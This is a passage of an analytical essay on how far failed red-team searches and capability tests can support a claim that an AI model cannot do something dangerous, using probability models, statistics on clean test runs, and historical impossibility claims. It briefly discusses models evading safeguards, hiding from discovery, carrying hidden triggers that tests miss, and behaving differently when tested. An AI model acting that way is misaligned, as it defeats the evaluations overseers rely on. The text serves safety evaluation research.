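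The comparison with chess is too favourable to an AI system in one respect, because the odds versions of the engine practised extensively against imitations of their opponents, while an AI model planning a serious crime may get no practice at all. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes, makes a similar point about models that try to evade safeguards. A red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, but a model that fails may be caught. This makes the third premise less likely to be true for harms that allow only one attempt. The point is less reassuring for computer break-ins, since an attacker can often rehearse on a copy of the software.

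### Whether any test could count against the argument

If a red team searches for a month and finds no way for a model to do something dangerous, a believer in unimaginable routes can reply that the model would find what the team missed. They can say the same after a year, so it seems that no search could count against the belief. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reports that many people regard claims about AI risk as "not just unjustified, but unjustifiable" by the methods their supporters use. People who think AI risk is a case of Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach a meaningful probability, will not accept a number for it.

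The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related complaint. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that much of the effort spent on predicting AI is misdirected because "we lack ways of resolving those predictions". They also consider superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If they are right, an argument that relied on superintelligence would fail before anyone could test it. The three premises do not rely on it, since a system can surprise its evaluators without being better than they are at everything.

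Yudkowsky anticipated the charge in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would make the same guess about either player's next move. He asks whether his belief that Kasparov is highly intelligent is then "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". It isn't, because the belief lets him predict that Kasparov will win, and it would be wrong if Kasparov kept losing.

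Evaluators could test the first premise in the same way. Before each test, they could list every method they think might work, then record the method the model used whenever it succeeded. They could also hide a flaw in a practice network, ask a red team to list the ways in, and see whether the model gets in by an unlisted route. If models almost always succeeded by listed methods, even on hard and varied tasks, the argument would be much weaker.

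Such tests can show how often evaluators miss something, but they cannot show whether there is a route to a harm that nobody can safely attempt. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who insists that a model must have some route to a particular harm, whatever the tests find, but not against someone who says only that evaluators miss routes at a certain rate, because tests could show that rate to be wrong.

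### Whether it would condemn every technology

A second objection is that the argument would also support false conclusions. The AI safety educator Robert Miles has compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In reply, titotal argues that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish, playing without its queen, could beat an amateur, and it couldn't. The later results from games with such handicaps weaken the example, but titotal's logic is sound, because an argument that leaves out the size of the disadvantage would also predict a win for a player with only a king.

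The objection also applies outside chess. Nobody can list all the ways in which electricity, cars or the internet might cause harm. If unlisted routes to harm were enough to defeat a claim of safety, nobody could call a new technology safe. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make exactly this objection, but their comparison with earlier technologies suggests it. They note that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have typically had unpredictable effects on society. They say that trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile.

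The best reply is that the first and third premises are false of cars and power stations, because they do not look for ways to cause harm. People who misuse a technology do, but evaluators are also people and can imagine much of what others might try. An AI model can search on its own behalf or a user's, and may consider methods that people would not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor on similar grounds, arguing that AI may be a different kind of thing from earlier technologies even if its effects also arrive gradually.

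The argument also does not apply equally to every AI system. GPT-2 could produce text that no evaluator had thought of, so in a sense it met the first premise, but it was far too weak to meet the third. The discount should therefore grow with the model's ability. The objection is valid against applying the same discount to GPT-2 and to the strongest current models.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the false comfort of prediction" and want institutions that can cope with effects nobody foresaw. Their position is a reason for calm about AI in general, but it doesn't support a developer's safety case that depends on a complete list of routes. They are closer to Yudkowsky than to the developers on whether such a list is possible.

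### Whether intelligence is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection concerns the second and third premises. They complain in the original essay, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that relying on the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence has made it hard to think clearly about advanced AI. They prefer to separate capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. A very capable system may still have little power if it lacks money, equipment, legal authority or access. They write in the later guide that many limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". A model cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

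They also argue that greater intelligence would help little on some tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, huge amounts of calculation give a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

Physics gives a clearer example. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times (5^12), so an error the size of an atom has grown to a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. No intelligence can predict the ball's path any further. A plan that needs this prediction will fail, though a clever planner might choose a plan that doesn't need it.

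*Playing in the dark* cites the Vietnam War as a case where brilliance did not help. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, brought in a group of gifted young analysts who reasoned carefully, but the outcome was still a catastrophe. This is weak evidence about AI, since the analysts were only very able humans and the other side had able people too. But it does show that a contest over legitimacy may have no solution for a cleverer planner to find.

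The objection is right that intelligence alone does not cause harm, and the argument is a bad one if it leaves out resources. But the objection has two weaknesses when applied to a safety case. First, an inability argument has to cover the model's users, who may already have money, equipment and access. A criminal group with a laboratory may need only the knowledge that the model supplies. Second, skill can reduce the resources required, just as training reduced the number of pieces a chess engine needed to win.

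The second weakness is that many external limits are safeguards. If a model can't do harm because a company has denied it access to a bank's systems, the company is arguing that the model is controlled, not that it is incapable. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not mind, because they think controlling AI is feasible and not especially hard, but a developer who relies on them has switched from an argument about inability to one about control. One of titotal's readers adds that control may itself be a contest of intelligence. titotal had imagined people discovering a hostile AI early and using their far greater resources against it, and the reader replied that such an AI would try not to be discovered.

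Limits that are not safeguards, such as a scarce material that every version of a weapon requires, can support the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, even without a list of the routes it might take.

### Discounting the claim or ignoring it

People who accept the argument can conclude that evaluators should give less weight to a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, to allow for routes they did not consider. A stronger conclusion is that evaluators should ignore such claims altogether, because a capable enough model will always find a way.

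The premises do not support the strong conclusion that a model's failure on the tests is worthless as evidence. That would be true only if a dangerous model were just as likely to fail as a harmless one, either because every route open to it was missing from the evaluators' list or because the tests could not detect the listed routes. The second premise is only that at least one working route may be missing. A model that can break into networks by a method nobody has imagined can probably also do it by some familiar methods, and competent tests have a good chance of detecting those. When the model fails, the evaluators can set aside most of the familiar routes, so the remaining risk is lower than before the test.

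Yudkowsky's version does not require the strong conclusion either. *Vingean uncertainty* says that people can know some things about minds more intelligent than their own, and that in a simple enough domain they may already know the best possible play.

The modest conclusion still matters in practice, because developers who argue that a model cannot do something dangerous need to be confident about what it could do after the tests, when people may retrain it, give it new tools or combine it with other software. In 2023, someone who had watched Stockfish lose nine games out of ten without its queen could be confident that it would go on losing to that opponent. They had much less reason to be confident about what another program could do once people had trained it for the task.

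## How far a failed search lowers the probability that a route exists

Suppose that a red team looks for a way in which a model could cause some harm, tests everything it can think of, and finds nothing that works. How much this should lower the probability that the model has a working route depends on three numbers:

- p is the probability, before the search, that a working route exists.
- c is coverage, the probability that the evaluators would have thought of a working route if one exists.
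- e is the probability that their tests would reveal a working route they had thought of.

There are two ways to explain the failure. Perhaps no route exists, which had probability 1 − p at the start. Or a route exists and the evaluators missed it. To find it they had to think of it and then test it successfully, which has probability c × e, so they miss it with probability 1 − ce. If the tests never give false alarms, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

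P(a route exists, given that the search failed) = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + 1 − p]

If p = 0.2, c = 0.5 and e = 0.9, the evaluators would find an existing route 45% of the time and miss it 55% of the time. A failed search therefore lowers the probability that a route exists from 20% to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.8), or about 12%. Improving the tests until e = 1 would lower it only a little further, to about 11%. Raising coverage to 0.9 instead, with e still at 0.9, would lower it to about 4.5%.

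### Why more runs of the same tests stop helping

Repeating a test gives the evaluators more chances to detect a route on their list, but it doesn't add routes to the list. Suppose that each run has a 30% chance of revealing a listed route that works, and that the runs are independent. After n runs, e = 1 − 0.7^n, which approaches 1. The probability that a route exists then approaches p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + 1 − p], and no number of further runs can take it below that floor. Starting from 20%, the figures are:

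| Coverage | After 1 run | After 5 runs | After 10 runs | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

After one run, coverage hardly matters, because the tests are so unreliable. After ten it matters more than anything else.

The floor is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − ce. Even perfect testing therefore only halves the odds when coverage is 0.5, and divides them by ten when it is 0.9. Lowering the probability from 20% to one in a million this way would require coverage of about 0.999996, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that figure for a list of cyberattacks.

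Coverage also depends on how many working routes the model has. The evaluators need to think of only one, so they are more likely to succeed if there are several. If they have an independent 30% chance of thinking of each of five routes, they have an 83% chance of thinking of at least one. A model that has only just become dangerous may have a single working route, in which case coverage would be 30%. A failed search is therefore weakest as evidence about models close to the danger level, the ones developers most need to judge correctly.

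A new red team can lower the floor because it may think of routes the first team missed. Suppose the second team also has coverage of 0.5 and misses routes independently of the first. If both teams test perfectly and find nothing, the probability that a route exists falls from 20% to 5.9%. But some routes are harder for everyone to think of. Suppose instead that each team has a 90% chance of thinking of any given route in one half of the possible routes, and a 10% chance for any given route in the other half. Each team's average coverage is still 0.5, but the chance that both miss the route rises from 25% to 41%, and the probability that a route exists falls only to 9.3%.

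### What a run of failures can rule out

Surgeons face a simpler version of the problem when no operation of a given kind has yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

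If each run succeeds with probability r, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − r)^n, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. A model that fails in all of 300 runs therefore has a success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 runs would fail no more than about one time in twenty.

This limit applies to the model as the evaluators ran it, on the kind of tasks they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't take their tasks from one. In the formula above, 300 failures help to establish that the listed routes don't work, but they don't change c.

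Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an extreme case in which all the harm comes from a group of requests that users make all the time but the tests almost never include. A clean test result then puts no upper limit on the harm in use, unless the evaluators can defend an assumption that links the two. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for models that behave differently when a hidden trigger is present. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs, m tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and no method of analysing the results can reduce the expected error below a level proportional to that probability. If one test input in a thousand contains the trigger, there is a 37% chance that a thousand tests all miss it.

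Even for the tasks it covers, a limit of 1% may not be reassuring. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success even if each attempt succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence. Those runs also need to be independent, and they often aren't, because people write test prompts as variations on a few templates. With ten variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 unrelated ones.

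*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators first choose a threshold at or above which the model's success rate would be too high. They then run a set number of independent trials and check whether the model succeeded few enough times to reject the possibility that its true rate is that high. Alternatively, they can check after each trial how much better a low rate explains the results than a high one, and stop when the difference is large enough. When the model lacks the ability, this second method takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

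Evaluators who test for many abilities need a stricter standard for each one, because every additional test is another chance to wrongly clear the model. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. For ten abilities and a threshold of 1%, evaluators would need about 530 clean runs per ability instead of 300. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

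Better statistics would fix that fault, but the conclusion would still be about a rate on the chosen tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Sampling works well for average performance in a known setting, though the number of tests needed generally grows with the number of unrelated settings. It can fail completely for a claim such as "this model never makes a mistake in addition", because the model may make all its mistakes on a small set of sums that nobody tried. Tests could likewise miss a dangerous ability that appears on only a few inputs. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluators know every task in the family and leave incomplete lists to future work, so even their favourable results apply only when the list is complete.

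### Whether failed red-team campaigns add up

Clean results are still evidence, and Kaur argues against people who call them worthless. A clean result from a test of ordinary size can be strong evidence about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones. Suppose that evaluators want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold. If the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result raises the odds in favour of the lower rate by less than 3%.

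Kaur also argues that skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one invented example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, count as a single campaign, and Kaur warns that evaluators could easily exaggerate their evidence by counting the attempts separately.

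By Kaur's formula, five failed campaigns would lower the odds that a route exists about 59,000-fold. This assumes that the campaigns are independent, so Kaur requires each to start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. But people with the same training can miss the same routes even if they share no information. If the 10% of dangerous models that a campaign misses are the ones whose working route no red team would think of, all five campaigns will miss them, and the five failures together will lower the odds at most tenfold.

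### Tests that thin out where the danger begins

So far e has been a single number, but evaluators usually test some levels of danger better than others. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model testing that is thorough at low levels and sparse at high ones. They place every dangerous ability on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. A "test sensitivity" r(y) describes how good the tests are at level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects an ability, and the paper assumes that this estimate may be too low but never too high.

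Suppose a model's true level, Y, is above a threshold T. The chance that the evaluators fail to detect this is e^(−R), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718… and R is the total sensitivity between T and Y. Tests below the threshold do not affect this chance.

With the threshold at 5, the model at 10 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per level, R is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, R is 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance can exceed 80%. Tests four times as sensitive below level 6 would still miss about 10% of the time if their sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above it, but would hardly ever miss if they were equally sensitive at every level.

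Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They also assume that dangers come in a single order, which is as doubtful here as in the argument that evaluators need to test only the easiest risk models. But their model does show where money spent on testing is wasted. In it, a group of routes that nobody has thought of is a stretch of the scale where tests have zero sensitivity, and better tests elsewhere cannot make up for that. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the level of current AI models and tests well above it.

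### Counting the routes that nobody found

Estimating how many routes are missing from a list is similar to estimating the size of an animal population when some of the animals are out of sight. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted this method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their reviewers had missed.

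Suppose that one red team lists 20 routes and another, working separately, lists 15, with 10 routes on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it appears to find about half of the routes that exist. Its own 15 should then be about half of the total, which makes the total 30. In general:

estimated total = (routes found by team 1 × routes found by team 2) / routes found by both

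The teams have listed 25 different routes between them, so about 5 remain unlisted. If exactly one of the 30 works, and it is equally likely to be any of them, coverage is 25/30, or 83%. With p = 0.2 and e = 0.9 as before, the probability that the model has a working route would be about 6% after a failed search.

This calculation assumes that all routes are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 40, of which 20 are obvious and 20 obscure, and that each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. On average each team lists 20 routes, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24. Together the teams have listed nearly that many, so they seem to have missed at most one, when they have actually missed about 16. The large overlap makes the teams look thorough, but it consists mostly of obvious routes.

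Routes that neither team could think of don't affect the calculation. Adding ten such routes to the original example would leave both lists unchanged, so the estimate would still be 5 unseen routes when there are actually 15. The estimated total can also be too high. If one team concentrates on software and the other on employees, for example, few routes will be on both lists, which raises the estimate.

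In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared estimates of this kind with the number of known faults. They used records of professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center looking for faults in eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known faults. They grouped the inspectors into hypothetical teams of two to six and applied several versions of the method to each team's findings.

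The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme overestimates. With three inspectors, the median estimate from one of the better versions was still 27% too low. Briand and colleagues recommend using more inspectors and a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others.

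On this evidence, two red teams are too few, and the method would probably perform worse in AI testing than it did in the study. The researchers could check the estimates only because somebody had found every fault they counted, so their results cannot show how the method performs on faults that nobody ever found, which are the closest equivalent of a route that no evaluator can imagine. An overlap estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two teams with the same task produce very different lists, both lists are clearly incomplete, but the teams could also produce the same incomplete list because they think alike.

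### Confidence in a whole chain of claims

A safety case makes other claims besides the completeness of a list, and doubts about each of them add to the overall doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked out how quickly these doubts add up for a small piece of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. This rests on three narrower claims, that monitoring detects every such attack within one day, that the developer revises the safety case within five more days, and that it takes the model offline within one more. Each of the three needs a supporting claim about its evidence, and a further claim must connect them to the conclusion, which makes seven components.

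If the seven components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer who is equally sure of every component must be about 99.3% sure of each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). If it were 95% sure of each, it would be only about 70% sure of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues think that 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these components, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

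Barrett and colleagues also try a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component. If the doubts about seven components are equal and total 5%, confidence in each must again be about 99.3%. They describe both methods as assuming independence, but the second does not need that assumption, because the chance that at least one component is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however they are related.

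Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic here, because the same staff and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. If the claims tend to be true or false together, multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that all of them are true. In the extreme case where all seven are true or all seven are false, 95% confidence in each claim gives 95% confidence that they are all true. But a shared cause of failure weakens evidence meant as a backup. Two red teams that each miss a route 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if they have the same blind spot.

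Every claim that a developer writes down can only lower the total, so a careful safety case may score worse than a vague one that leaves out its assumptions. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach, let analysts correct for this by raising the figure by hand. The result then depends on the analyst's judgement again, and they advise caution about treating the final probabilities as absolute.

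### When a mistake is more likely than the calculated risk

A safety case may arrive at a very small probability of disaster, but that figure assumes the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very small risks the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the risk it calculates. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

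P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure. This added risk remains even if the report calls the catastrophe impossible, because that conclusion depends on the argument being sound.

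The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. In about 30 steps, physicists had argued that the risk of it creating a destructive form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk they calculated.

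The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. The case supports Ord and colleagues on how easily experts miss a flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

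*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of much smaller probabilities, below 10^−40, for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be anywhere near that sure that they have made no mistake.

For AI, Buhl and colleagues' sketch used a limit of a one in ten million chance per year. A developer might calculate a risk far below that. But if its inability argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the true risk is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit, however precise the original calculation was.

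Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate risks, uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. To the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, they reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the estimate is still about one in ten million.

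The weak point is P(X given not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is, yet the conclusion depends on it as much as on the chance of a flaw. For an AI model, evaluators should estimate it from what else they know about the model. If the model does very badly at every related task, a flaw in the safety case is unlikely to mean that it is dangerous, but that becomes much more likely if the model nearly passed the tests for dangerous capabilities.

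A second argument can also reduce the risk if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black holes would quickly decay. They then argued that any that didn't decay would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and finally that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the case where the previous one is wrong. When evaluators argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, a second batch of tests based on the same list of routes doesn't add this protection, because it would miss the same unlisted routes as the first.

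### Where the numbers could come from

Of the three numbers in the first formula, e is the easiest to measure. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model that evaluators already know has the ability. If the tests reveal the ability in 18 of 20 attempts on such a model, e is about 0.9. Kaur found that developers often build suitable models but almost never publish how well their tests did on them. This estimate of e will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it notices a test. Evaluators can also check the estimate against measured elicitation gaps.

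Coverage is harder to estimate. One source of evidence is the overlap between what different red teams find. Another is the practice network with a hidden flaw, mentioned earlier, but this will overstate coverage because a person thought of the planted route. The best direct evidence may come from tests that models pass. If a model succeeds 60 times, always by a method that the evaluators had listed beforehand, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on how often it uses unlisted methods in tasks of that kind. Whether coverage is as good for a harm that nobody can safely test is a matter of judgement.

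To choose p, evaluators could start with how often past claims of impossibility have failed, then adjust for how the model does on related tasks and how quickly its predecessors improved. No starting point is neutral. After 300 failures, a common "neutral" prior that treats all success rates as equally likely puts the chance of success on the next run at 0.33%, while another common choice gives 0.17%. Both also assume that the success rate is not exactly zero, so neither can be used to estimate the probability that a route exists. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything one knows to choose the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

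Much of the evidence here is expert opinion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, defends using it. The essay argues that risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities but still have to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice. Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models act as a panel of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text may well overlook the same routes.

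The result depends heavily on inputs that are very uncertain. Suppose reasonable people put p anywhere from 5% to 40% and coverage from 0.3 to 0.9. Even with perfect tests, the probability that a route exists after a failed search could then be as low as 0.5% or as high as 32%. The formula can't settle such a disagreement, but a reviewer can use it to work out how much coverage a developer's claim implies. If a developer accepts that p was 20% and says the tests have lowered the probability to 1%, it is claiming coverage of at least 0.96, and the reviewer can ask for evidence of that.

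## What past claims of impossibility show

Evaluators who need a starting probability that a dangerous route exists could ask how often experts have been wrong to call something impossible. The famous cases overstate this rate because correct claims of impossibility rarely become famous, and people often repeat the famous ones without the qualifications in the original texts. The experts also had different grounds for their claims. Some could not see a method, while others had a proof, which can be wrong about the real world if it starts from a false premise.

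### Experts who could see no method

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte claimed in *Cours de philosophie positive* that people could never study the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies by any means ("par aucun moyen"), because they could only look at them. He accepted that people could work out their shapes, distances, sizes and motions. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs light of particular colours, so the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight can be used to identify elements in the sun. Astronomers soon did the same for other stars.

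Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, but he wrongly assumed that light could reveal only position, size and movement. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of the dark lines two decades before Comte wrote, though nobody yet knew what they meant. Comte went on to say that it would be rash to fix the limits of knowledge with strict precision, which people who quote him usually leave out.

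In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb declined to answer his own question with a flat no, because critics would remind him of philosophers who had called things impossible that people later did. He mentioned one example, that astronomers could now identify the gases in distant stars. He still concluded that, without a new metal or a new force, the first successful flying machine would carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

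Newcomb was more definite in an essay that Today in Science History dates to October 22, 1903. In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he considered it as certain as any physical fact that nobody could use "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" to build a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after that date. Their longest flight that day covered only 852 feet, but by October 1905 they had flown 24 miles.

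Popular accounts of Newcomb's claim often drop the word "known". He allowed that a great discovery might make flight possible, and in the magazine version he called this "quite likely" in the twentieth century. His claim was wrong even with this qualification, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed in 1903.

Newcomb's main argument against flying machines was that weight grows faster than wing area. If a builder doubles every dimension of a machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the weight. This is true, but it rules out less than Newcomb thought. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design instead of just enlarging it, and Newcomb accepted that his argument applied only to machines of the same design. A larger machine can also fly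 faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can support itself by flying about 1.4 times (√2) as fast.

Newcomb understood that speed helped, but he objected that a fast machine could not stop without falling, and doubted that any inventor had "even put upon paper" a proven way to land one. But Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s and had landed safely after nearly all of them. Newcomb also discussed steam and electric engines but not petrol ones, although the failed machine that prompted his essay, built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, had a petrol engine.

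Langley had also flown a steam-powered model of about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in 1896. In an article reprinted by the Library of America (2013), he said he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight". Newcomb made his remark about the insect five years after that flight. The engineer Octave Chanute, who had studied earlier failures and experimented with gliders, judged the problem much better than Newcomb, who had reasoned from general principles. In *Chanute Experiments*, Chanute named a light enough engine and stability in the air as the main obstacles, and expected rapid progress once inventors overcame them.

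Thirty years later Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made an equally famous mistake. On September 11, 1933, he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in atoms "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011) includes a longer quotation from *The Times*, which shows that he was discussing beams of protons and said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and very few protons reach a nucleus. The beam therefore uses far more energy than the occasional hit releases. In a Web of Stories recording, a listener also remembered this as Rutherford's reason.

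Within two days, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times printed a stronger version of the claim. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he had also dismissed a much larger set of methods.

The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and thought of a way around the obstacle. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's laboratory, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron could start a chain reaction that needed no beam to keep it going. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

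When Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, he did not know of an element that could sustain one, and the beryllium reaction he proposed would have absorbed energy. Physicists were not foolish to ignore him before nuclear fission was discovered in December 1938. Four years after that discovery, a team under Enrico Fermi, who had himself doubted the idea, ran the first chain reaction. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that it was a remote possibility and, when pressed for a number, said 10%. An expert who dismisses a danger may still think there is a 10% chance that it is real.

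An expert may also have a reason to sound more certain than he is. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played this down because he feared a terrible weapon. That would explain why Rutherford ignored the neutron, which his own laboratory had discovered, but it relies on a guess about his motives.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had less evidence for his claim than Newcomb or Rutherford had for theirs. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the usual way takes n² small multiplications, because you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other. At a seminar in Moscow in 1960, Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student who attended, later thought Kolmogorov believed this because people had multiplied numbers for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if there were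 one.

Karatsuba found one within a week. To multiply 47 by 62, you would normally need four products: 4 × 6, 4 × 2, 7 × 6 and 7 × 2. He used three:

- 4 × 6 = 24
- 7 × 2 = 14
- (4 + 7) × (6 + 2) = 88

Subtracting the first two from the third gives 50, the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 2,400 + 500 + 14 = 2,914. For longer numbers, you repeatedly split the numbers in half and apply the same trick. For n-digit numbers, the number of small multiplications then grows as n^1.585 instead of n². With 1,024 digits, it falls from 1,048,576 to 59,049.

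Hardly anyone looked for a faster way to multiply before there were computers, because ordinary multiplication was fast enough. The thousands of years without one were therefore weak evidence that none existed. They would have been strong evidence if mathematicians had spent them searching. How long people have wanted to do something is little evidence that it is impossible unless one also knows how many of them tried new ways of doing it.

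### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

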